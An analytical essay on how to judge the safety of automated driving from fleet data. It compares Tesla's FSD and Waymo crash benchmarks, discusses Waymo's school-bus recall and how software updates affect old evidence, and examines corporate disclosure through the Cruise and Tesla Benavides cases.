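Tesla argues that FSD doesn't need to be compared with the US average. It calls the comparison with its own hand-driven cars "the most direct and statistically valid" one, since the same telemetry records both groups. This is a good answer to much of the criticism. It avoids comparing crashes counted by airbag deployment with crashes counted by towing, and it removes most of the difference in the cars' age and equipment. The obvious remaining problem, as in the example, is that drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and they do so more often on motorways.

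Tesla's Article 39 page has enough detail to test this. It covers January to October 2025 in North America and compares FSD on the latest hardware with manually driven cars that have active safety features.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles | Major collisions per million FSD miles | Per million hand-driven miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
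| Main through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 3.2 |
| Busier local roads | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| Residential and access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2.5 |

If hand-driven Teslas had covered FSD's miles on the same mix of roads, they would have had about 750 major collisions, compared with FSD's 382. FSD's collision rate is therefore lower by a factor of about 2.0 after adjusting for road mix, and it is lower on all four types of road. A useless system used in the same places would have looked about 1.3 times as safe as driving by hand before this adjustment and no safer after it, so FSD does much better on this test.

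Driving conditions can differ even on roads of the same type. Tesla acknowledges on the same page that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that these could affect when drivers engage FSD. It describes the results as "observational associations" rather than estimates of what FSD causes. Reuters reported that research shows motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic where it feels unsafe. Koopman mentions reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers.

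Suppose that a third of hand-driven miles on a given type of road are difficult, because of rain, darkness or heavy traffic, and that cars crash four times as often on them. A system that was no safer than hand driving would look twice as safe if drivers used it only on the easy miles. If they used it half as often in difficult conditions as in easy ones, so that a fifth of its miles were difficult, it would look 1.25 times as safe. With these figures, driver choice could explain the whole factor of two only if drivers avoided FSD almost completely in bad conditions.

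Location can matter just as much. Hand-driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million miles on European motorways, compared with 0.213 on North American ones. The European rate is 45% lower even though neither group was using FSD, and Tesla reports the same reduction for FSD on North American motorways. If people who use FSD tend to live in places with safer roads, some of its apparent benefit will come from those roads. Koopman suspects that FSD users are also more mature drivers and live in wealthier areas.

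The two groups also contain somewhat different cars, because the FSD figures cover only the latest hardware while the hand-driven group includes older Teslas. Tesla can make a closer comparison, as it did in a separate study of lane changes, where it limited the hand-driven group to cars with the latest hardware whose owners had enabled FSD. On motorways, it recorded eight minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD, and 528 in 106 million by hand.

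That is a reduction of 99%, far more than the 52% Tesla reports for all minor collisions on motorways. FSD may be particularly good at changing lanes. But people also change lanes in a hurry, to make an exit or avoid something ahead, so their lane changes may have been harder than FSD's. If Tesla calculated its overall collision rates for the same owners, it would at least remove the differences between cars and many of those between drivers.

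Tesla's latest European figures have the same strengths and weaknesses on a smaller scale. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that FSD had 12 crashes in 102 million kilometres in five countries. Hand-driven Teslas with active safety features crashed 4.1 times as often per kilometre, a ratio that had been 5.2 in July. Motorways made up 64% of the FSD distance but 45% of the hand-driven distance. Over the same distance and mix of roads as FSD, hand-driven cars would have had about 40 crashes, which reduces the ratio to 3.4. Because FSD had only 12 crashes, chance alone leaves a range of about 1.9 to 6.5 around that ratio.

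Koopman concludes that Tesla's report shows nothing useful about FSD's safety, and that a fair comparison might find it more dangerous on than off. That conclusion goes a little too far now that Tesla has published the breakdown by road. For FSD to be more dangerous, driver choice, location and missing crashes would together have to skew the comparison by more than a factor of two. Tesla hasn't ruled that out, but the figures are still some evidence that an attentive driver with FSD crashes less than one without it, though they don't show how FSD would perform without the driver.

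### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo has no human-driven fleet of its own for comparison, so it has to build its benchmark from public records of other people's driving. It cites two papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* for the method. Scanlon and colleagues set out the benchmarks in 2024, and Kusano and colleagues extended them in 2025 and applied them to 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo uses the same approach for its current figures. It advises against using a national average because crash rates vary widely from place to place.

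The benchmark starts with state crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. The resulting rates differ greatly between cities. After Waymo's adjustments, human drivers in San Francisco are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix.

Waymo then compares its own crashes with human crashes of the same kind: those in which any vehicle's airbag fired, those that caused injuries, and those that caused serious injuries. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The crash rates must also use the same unit. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles. If a Waymo travels 100 miles and hits somebody else's car, that is one crash in 100 Waymo miles. Comparing those rates would make the Waymo look twice as dangerous,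 even though each car had one crash in 100 miles.

Waymo avoids this by counting the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. In 2022, for every million miles driven in the US, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes, with 3.3 vehicles involved in them. Tesla also counts vehicles, so its US average doesn't have this problem either.

The next step corrects for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% are missing, so Waymo multiplies the recorded human rate by about 1.47 (100 divided by 68). This correction favors Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo uses the recorded numbers for serious injuries and also for airbag crashes, where it has no good estimate of how many go unreported. If the police miss some of those crashes, the human benchmark is too low.

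Finally, Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within each county, with a method from Chen and colleagues. It divides the map into small cells, takes the human crash rate in each, and weights it by the share of Waymo's miles there:

*benchmark = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …*

Here r is the human crash rate in a cell and w is the share of Waymo's miles in it. Suppose that people crash once per million miles in the suburbs and four times per million in the city centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their overall rate is 1.6. A taxi service that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. Without the adjustment, a service that had halved the crash rate in both places would appear about as safe as human drivers.

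### What Waymo's benchmark leaves uncorrected

Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because the public mileage figures are annual averages. The benchmark is too low, and so unfair to Waymo, if its taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, and too high if they do a smaller share. The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and reporting may be better or worse in Waymo's cities. The company can also decide when to operate, so if it kept its cars off the road during a storm, the benchmark would still include other drivers' crashes in that storm.

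Waymo compares itself with all human drivers in its areas, including drunk and distracted ones and people in old cars. That benchmark is right for a city that wants to know how the taxis affect its current crash rate, but wrong for a sober person with a new car who is deciding whether to drive or take a Waymo. To make a comparison for that person, the company would need to know how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which public records don't show. Those records don't provide a benchmark for human taxi drivers either. In a study of insurance claims, Waymo's advantage barely shrank when the benchmark was newer cars.

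A Waymo never has a driver who could be hurt, and between rides it is empty. This lowers the number of injury crashes without making the driving better. Waymo responds convincingly that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag fired are also down by 82%.

David Zipper, a fellow at MIT, argues that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human one (Fortune, 2026). If "equivalent" means the same trip at the same hour with a sober driver in a new car, Zipper is right that nobody has measured it. But the human rate of airbag crashes is about 5.5 times Waymo's, so the result would have to change a great deal to reverse the conclusion. Even if half of the human crashes were removed from the benchmark, Waymo's rate would still be 63% lower. These figures don't apply to freeways,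 which the benchmark excludes, or to snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities.

### Why the smaller dataset gives the better comparison

Waymo's comparison with human drivers is clearly stronger than Tesla's, even though Tesla has more data. Tesla's February figures included 4.4 billion FSD miles, about 16 times as many as Waymo had driven by June. Tesla also had around 35 billion manually driven miles to compare them with.

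The number of crashes is no longer the main source of uncertainty for either company. Tesla's factor of 2.0, after the adjustment for roads, has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 2.2. Waymo's factor of 5.5 for airbag crashes is based on about 80 events and has a wider interval, roughly 4.4 to 6.9. But an error of a factor of two in the comparison would eliminate FSD's advantage, while eliminating Waymo's would take an error of a factor of 5.5. More FSD miles would narrow Tesla's interval but would not correct for differences in traffic, weather or drivers' choices.

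Waymo's comparison with human drivers is better than Tesla's partly because its taxis are driverless, so no driver can take over the difficult miles and leave the software with the easy ones. But Waymo also put a lot of work into finding the right human miles for comparison, while Tesla compared crashes in which its airbags deployed with the country's tow-away crashes, even though the same data contained a better match.

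Tesla could use its scale to solve the problem of driver choice. It controls access to FSD, so it could offer three free months to half a million randomly chosen owners who don't have it, and compare them with another half a million who don't get the offer. Tesla would count every crash in both groups, whether FSD was on or off, so drivers' choices about when to use it wouldn't bias the comparison.

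If each car is driven 10,000 miles a year and crashes at the current rate for hand-driven Teslas, the group without the offer would have about 630 major collisions. If FSD halves the crash rate and the other group uses it for a third of its miles, that group would have about 530. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. Few companies have enough cars to run such an experiment in three months.

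## Using the data to improve the system, and what each update does to the evidence

For an experiment like that, Tesla would have to leave FSD unchanged for three months or accept that it was testing several versions at once. Companies that run automated cars keep changing the software, and they base many of the changes on data from the fleet. This may be the best use of so much data, but it means their safety statistics include miles driven by software no longer in use.

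### From a clip to a new release

A Tesla has eight exterior cameras and records far more video than it could send over a mobile network, so engineers have to decide in advance which footage to collect. They write triggers, which are conditions that make the car save a short clip and upload it. A trigger can be the driver grabbing the wheel, hard braking, or a mismatch between what the software predicted another car would do and what it did. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's work on AI, described using 221 triggers for a single project.

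People called labelers then mark what is in the clip, such as lanes, signs and pedestrians, and whether the car drove well. Software can do part of this work. A cyclist half hidden in one frame may be in plain view two seconds later, so a program that has the whole clip can use the later frame to label the earlier one correctly.

Engineers add the labelled clips to the training data, retrain the software and run the new version on old recordings. This replay shows whether it now detects what the old version missed, but not how other drivers would have responded to it. If the new version brakes where the old one didn't, the car behind still moves exactly as it did in the recording. To find out what would have happened next, engineers need a simulator, and the result then depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are. If the new version passes, the company usually sends it to a few cars,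 then to the rest, and watches for problems, which may become the next triggers.

### What more miles add

A large fleet helps most with finding rare situations. Suppose a loose horse on a motorway occurs once in 10 million miles, and engineers want 1,000 examples of it. Tesla's US fleet covers more than 30 billion miles a year, counting manual driving, so it would come across about 58 a week and could collect all 1,000 in four months. Waymo's cars, at 4 million miles a week, would need 48 years, so Waymo would have to stage the situation or simulate it.

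Yet Waymo runs by far the larger driverless service, so a shortage of clips clearly hasn't kept it from taking the lead. Clips may still matter, because the two companies' cars also differ in their sensors and maps.

Scaling up training brings diminishing returns. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo, in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), trained models of different sizes on a dataset of 500,000 hours of driving. The models got better at predicting traffic as a power law of the computing used to train them, and they also drove better in simulation. Under a power law, each further improvement of the same proportion requires multiplying the computing by the same factor. If ten times the computing halves the error, halving it again takes a hundred times the original amount. The study also found that, as the amount of computing grows, the best model size grows 1.5 times as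 fast as the best amount of data. A company that collects more miles without building bigger models will waste some of them, and the computer in the car limits how big a model can be.

A more basic limitation is that triggers catch only events that somebody thought to look for, or that made the driver or the software react. If the car runs a stop sign on an empty road and the driver doesn't notice, the error may not set off a trigger.

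### What Tesla's former labelers described

Nine former Tesla labelers and a former self-driving engineer described this work to Reuters for the investigation in Carrier Management. Three said that a team in Palo Alto, known informally as the "trauma team", worked on near misses with pedestrians and had special permission to see the footage. Some clips reached other teams anyway. Two former employees had seen drivers take over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise people in crosswalks, and two others recalled cars nearly hitting children. Five said that specific teams worked on FSD's trouble with school buses.

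Four of them said managers often started projects in response to news stories or social media posts. One project followed a video in which sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Another followed news reports of Teslas failing to stop at railway crossings. Speeding appeared regularly in the clips, but five employees said engineers and managers treated it as a low priority.

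In the Utah office, two large screens showed how many miles FSD drove between driver interventions. One former employee said the figure "would go up and down like the stock market", without consistent improvement. Two employees said each update improved some kinds of driving and worsened others.

Reuters didn't see the videos, but several labelers independently described similar failures, so their accounts are good evidence that these failures happened. The accounts are also good evidence of how the office chose its work. They can't establish how often FSD fails, because labelers mostly see clips that a trigger or an engineer picked out, and so see far more failures per hour than any driver does. Seven of the former labelers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. That may be sound judgement, but someone who spent a year watching clips of human drivers' near misses might also be reluctant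 to ride with a human driver.

The detail about the screens is more interesting because they displayed an actual rate, but it comes from one person's memory. An unsteady rate could mean that some versions were worse than the ones before them, that drivers had started using FSD on harder roads, or that drivers had become quicker to intervene after an update changed how the car behaved. Tesla could tell these explanations apart by comparing versions on the same roads.

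The news-driven projects pose a different problem for Tesla's argument. The company had dismissed press reports as anecdotes, but its own staff used them to decide what to look for in its billions of miles of driving data. This is sensible engineering, since engineers wouldn't write a trigger for something like a reflection from a wristwatch until somebody had seen one.

### Waymo and the school buses

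A Waymo case is the fullest public test of whether the company with the data finds a fault first. On 22 September 2025, one of Waymo's driverless cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while children were getting off on the right. A phone video went viral, and NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October. The opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), says media reports prompted the investigation and lists only that incident. NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been others, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

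The Atlanta case led the Austin Independent School District, in Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras, which record vehicles passing while the stop arm is out. A district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district discovered the Waymo violations in this review, and that bus drivers hadn't reported any. The cameras had been recording them since the first week of school in August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. On 29 October, with 12 violations on record, the district wrote to Waymo asking for $2,100 in unpaid fines and immediate action.

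Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's chronology. Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then kept going, also on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated an increase in such events and traced it to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

The release had changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. An older feature moves the car out of the way when it is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. On 30 October, the day after the district's letter, a Waymo committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. All affected cars had the fix by 17 November,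 and on 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions.

The school district had the earliest known recordings but hadn't looked at them. Waymo noticed the rise in its own data only in October, after the Atlanta video and possibly after NHTSA had contacted it about the incident. That video led both NHTSA and the school district to start looking. Waymo might well have found the fault anyway, but the public record doesn't show whether it would have.

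Waymo's data were much better than the district's for explaining the fault. The district could prove that cars were passing its buses, but more bus footage would not have revealed the cause, which was an interaction between a prediction method and a rule about priority vehicles. Waymo identified the cause and had a fix within about six weeks of the first event it attributed to the fault.

The two sides' counts also differ. Austin ISD put the total at 19 in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. Some of the other seven may have had a different cause, particularly those from before the new release reached most of the fleet.

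### Whether the fix worked

The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix because Waymo was still installing it. The latest violation that NewsNation described was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished.

Later cases are harder to explain away. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, and that it wouldn't suspend service around schools as the district had asked. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two of its cars. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the district's head of transportation said in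 School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By the middle of January the district's count had reached 24. (Education Week (2026) gives 23.)

Before the fix, the district counted about 1.5 violations a week. From 17 November to mid-January it counted five, over about five and a half weeks of school, excluding holidays. At the old rate, it would have counted about eight. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would have been more than a one-in-five chance of a count this low, so the Austin count couldn't show by January whether Waymo had reduced violations.

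One of the January cases had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. It asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No repair to the prediction software would have prevented this. The case might also be hard to find in the company's records, because a search for cars that passed an active school bus would probably miss an encounter that the assistant had marked as something else. The camera on the bus can record such a case whether or not anyone at Waymo recognises the bus.

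Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop. When NewsNation reported on the case, the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August, and Waymo's 19 violations are about 0.3% of that number. Waymo's cars did worse than ordinary drivers if they made up less than 0.3% of the traffic meeting Austin's school buses, and better if they made up more. Testing Waymo's claim properly would require counts of how many stopped school buses its cars and other traffic had met. Waymo can get its own count from its logs.

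Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported that the investigation had come to include another passing, on 25 March 2026. In November, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

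The fact that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show how well it worked, because the count isn't adjusted for how often the cars encountered school buses. The faulty release was in wide use for about eight weeks, or some 16 million miles. Waymo then drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone. If encounters with school buses rose in line with mileage, a fix that cut the rate of incidents per encounter by 80% would still have left 20 incidents after it for every 16 before. The later incidents prove that the fix was incomplete, but judging whether it was poor or fairly good requires figures that NHTSA keeps confidential.

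### What an update does to the old miles

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before the faulty release. If the company's account of the fault is right, the data from those miles could not have revealed it, because the behaviour didn't yet exist.

Every update creates this problem to some degree, because a company needs a long record of unchanged software to judge how safe it is. The faster the company uses what it learns to update the software, the less driving data it has on any one version. If it froze the software for two years, it could measure safety much better, but the software would be worse than if the company had kept updating it.

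Updates are often small, and a change to one part of the software often leaves evidence about the rest intact. But the school-bus fault came from a feature that Waymo hadn't changed, so a reviewer who examined only what was new in the August release could easily have missed it.

The strictest way to handle updates is to restart the mileage count with each one. Waymo's cars drove about 16 million miles on the August release while it was in wide use. Human drivers would have had about 3.4 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so zero crashes of that kind would be just enough to show, at the usual 95% level, that the release had a lower rate than human drivers. For deaths, RAND's calculation requires 275 million miles without one, and 16 million is only 6% of that.

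Restarting the count works somewhat better for common crashes. At its usual rate, Waymo would have had about five crashes in which an airbag fired over those miles, compared with 26 for human drivers. That difference is large enough to show that the release was better than human drivers, but not that it was as good as the previous release. Even if the update had doubled the crash rate, there would have been about an even chance that the count stayed within the random variation expected at the old rate.

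At the other extreme, a company can combine the miles from all its software versions into a cumulative safety statistic. This is cautious if the software is improving, because the older, worse versions make the current one look more dangerous than it is. But if a new version is worse, the statistic understates its danger. After 100 million miles at an old crash rate, ten million miles at double that rate raise the cumulative crash rate by only 9%.

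### How much old evidence to keep

Between these extremes, an assessor can keep some of the old evidence and discount the rest. Insurers have done this for a long time, because they have to set prices for customers with short records. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies their method to Waymo and treats each software release as a sudden change in the risk. An insurer estimates the new crash rate as a weighted average of the new record and the wider one. In a simplified form of Jang's model, the weight on the new record is

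*Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)*

where N is the number of crashes in the new record and τ measures how much the underlying rates differ from one group to the next. Jang derives the formula for cities, but the same reasoning applies to software versions. Suppose versions typically differ by about 30%, so that τ is 0.3. After five crashes, the new version's own record gets a weight of 31%, and after 50 crashes it gets 82%.

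The weight given to a new version's own record depends on crashes rather than miles, so for deaths it hardly rises as miles accumulate. At the rate implied by the two deaths in Waymo's record, a version that drives 16 million miles would be involved in 0.12 deaths on average, which gives its own record a weight of about 1%. Any estimate of its death rate would therefore come almost entirely from older versions and from the assumption about how much versions differ. A company with a long history of releases can estimate that difference better than an outsider can. But ordinary updates may be a poor guide to the rare one that goes badly wrong.

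Safety engineers have approached the same question by asking how long a system will probably run without an accident. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers a new type of airliner, which might make only 1,000 test flights before certification but may make tens of millions of flights in service if it succeeds. At first, the authorities need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few of the aircraft are flying, rather than in the type's whole lifetime. If those months pass safely, the added experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. The paper calls this bootstrapping.

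Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out the idea for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021). The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simple case. An assessor is 90% confident that a car is free of any fault that could cause a certain kind of accident. If there is a fault, nobody knows how often it strikes. Let *s* be the chance that a fleet with the fault would get through a year without an accident. After one clean year, the chance of a second with the same mileage is

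*(0.9 + 0.1s²) / (0.9 + 0.1s)*

After one clean year, a second is likely if *s* is close to 1, because the fault is then very rare, and also if *s* is close to 0, because the fault would almost certainly have appeared already. The chance of a second clean year is lowest, at 97.4%, when *s* is about 0.49. Before the first year, the assessor could guarantee only a 90% chance of a clean year. If the fleet grows tenfold for the second year, the guaranteed chance drops to about 93%, so the fleet has to grow gradually.

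All of this assumes that the second year's software is no worse than the first year's. If there is a 5% chance that an update introduces a new fault, the guarantee for the second year falls from 97.4% to about 92.5%. More clean miles on the old version could raise it towards 95% but never beyond, because the remaining 5% of doubt is about the update. Only tests of the new version, or miles driven with it, can reduce that doubt.

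Researchers are still working out how to justify relying on evidence gathered before a software change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent methods that draw on safe operation before the change, either by assuming that the change was an improvement or by using the assessor's earlier confidence that the software has no faults. Both approaches need to be justified with evidence from outside the mileage record. Assuming that Waymo's August release was an improvement would have been wrong about school buses, even if the release drove better in every other respect.

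### New cities and new roads

Moving the same software to a new place creates the same difficulty, because the old miles were driven under different conditions. Jang studied 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, with more than 90% of the miles in three of them. Each city's own record received a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of every estimate came from elsewhere. Using data from other cities predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately, which supports Waymo's view that its experience carries over.

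If Waymo has never driven in a city, there is no local record to correct the one borrowed from other cities. Jang made forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver, and a standard starting assumption about how much cities differ gave ranges spanning several orders of magnitude. A tighter assumption narrowed them. That assumption may have been reasonable, but the extra precision came from it and not from more driving. Jang also allows for a version that does well in one city and badly in another, as might happen if a company trained it mostly on Phoenix streets and then used it in San Francisco.

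*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a case in which the new conditions should be easier, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. The assessor starts out 80% confident in the system. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new conditions, that confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%, and more of them can't raise it further. As with the software update, this ceiling depends largely on what the assessor believed beforehand.

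The new conditions may also contain things that the old ones lacked. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledges a Waymo recall of up to 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's miles on city streets, however many, included no motorway roadworks. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its cars because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA noted that while Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it restricted where and when the cars could run in bad weather and updated their maps. A driverless operator can impose such restrictions within days, and they are a good response to a gap in the evidence because they keep the cars in conditions where their record still applies.

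A company can also prepare its software for one particular place. Former labelers told Reuters that before Tesla's robotaxi launch in Austin, the Utah office doubled to about 300 people, who worked mainly on making that launch go smoothly. They annotated video of the launch zone's stop lights and signs and trained the software on specific manoeuvres on particular streets. "You can't get creative outside of that," one said. A good record in such a zone would be evidence about that zone, and another city would need the same work before anyone could expect the same result.

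Removing the human supervisor is a larger change than most updates. Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of FSD with nobody in the driver's seat. The 10 billion miles that customers drove with FSD don't measure how often the software would crash unsupervised, because the record of a mistake usually ends when the driver takes over.

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes in the federal reports up to the end of September, with three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Motorhead took this as a sign that the service was becoming less safe. But the fleet was also expanding, and monthly counts alone can't show whether the cars were driving worse or just driving more miles. Tesla could work this out because it has the mileage for each month and each software version.

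## Whether the company reports what it knows

Outsiders could do the same calculation only if Tesla published those mileages. A company can keep complete records and analyse them well but still give outsiders, who have only its statements to go on, a false picture. It can do this without lying, by publishing an average but not the breakdown, or by describing a crash but leaving out the embarrassing part. A company also may not know what is in its own records, since a file can sit on its servers for years without anyone opening it.

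### Reasons to hide bad news and reasons to report it

A company that judges its own product gains from a favourable verdict. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Elon Musk has said Full Self-Driving decides whether Tesla is worth a lot of money or "basically zero". This incentive can bias the results even if everyone is honest. If analysts recheck only the figures that look bad, more of the errors that flatter the product survive.

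Companies can reply that they also lose the most if they are wrong about safety. A dangerous car brings lawsuits, recalls and lost permits, and a concealed danger usually costs the company more than an admitted one. This gives the company a strong reason to find out whether its cars are safe, but a weaker reason to publish what it finds, because it can use a bad finding to fix the car without telling anyone.

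Suppose that disclosing a bad fact costs a company D, and that concealing it costs P if someone finds out, which happens with probability q. In money terms alone, disclosure is the cheaper choice when

*q × P > D*

If disclosing a problem would cost a company $10 million and being caught hiding it would cost $200 million, disclosure is the better financial choice whenever the chance of being caught is above 5%. Large penalties therefore do little to encourage disclosure if outsiders have almost no way of finding out. They also do little to discourage flattering statistics, since a company that picks a generous benchmark hasn't hidden a crash and may not have broken any reporting rule.

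### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is a clear case of a company that knew something important and left it out of its reports. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

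Cruise staff met officials the next day and played them video of the crash. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging later from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the meeting. Quinn Emanuel blamed bad leadership and hostility towards regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators.

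In its first two written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, Cruise described the collision but omitted the dragging, and a bad connection can't explain that omission.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, citing the danger of the cars and the incomplete account. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and acknowledged that it had failed regulators and the public. In December 2024 General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into the company, stopped funding its robotaxis, citing the cost and the competition.

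The threat of severe penalties didn't lead Cruise to report accurately. More than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging on 3 October, when all the penalties it later received were already possible. California found out because two agencies compared what they had been told. The three fines came to only about $2.1 million, but losing the permits stopped Cruise's business in the city where it had been growing. Supporters of self-reporting can point out that these penalties give other operators good reason to mention everything.

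### The Benavides crash data

A later case against Tesla depended on a file that the company said it didn't have. On 25 April 2019 George McGee, who was using Autopilot, drove a Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while reaching for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla discussed this crash in its 2023 reply to the Washington Post, when the file showing what the car's cameras had detected was still missing.

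Tesla calls this file a collision snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report that the car uploaded it automatically after the crash, that Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. The plaintiffs' forensic engineer testified that all of this happened within minutes (quoted in Electrek, 2025). About two months later, a highway patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre and left with files that a technician said were corrupted. The technician attested that he had never switched on the unit containing the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

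The plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the snapshot when they recovered the computers from the police. In October 2024, a hacker known as greentheonly searched a copy of their data and within minutes found the snapshot and proof that Tesla had received it. A member of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the server copy, but the company later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

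Both sides used the recovered data at the trial. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 miles an hour, it would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs said the data showed that the car had detected the danger and had not warned the driver. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, argued that the video showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, and that Tesla would never have hidden evidence so helpful to its case. He called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety.

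In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge, Beth Bloom, had not found sufficient evidence that Tesla withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering it. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, partly because the plaintiffs had told the jury about a cover-up that the court had not found. It argued that how a company handles a file after a crash can't show whether the car was defective when it was sold. That is a fair point about the car, but how Tesla handled the file does bear on its reliability as a source. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was still pending that summer. On 9 July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did the attorneys general of Florida,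 Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Either Tesla hid evidence about a death or, as it says, it couldn't find the file. Its explanation would clear it of dishonesty, but it would also mean that for more than five years Tesla didn't know what its own records showed about a fatal crash, even though the police and the victims' lawyers had asked. That weakens the argument that the company with the data knows best.

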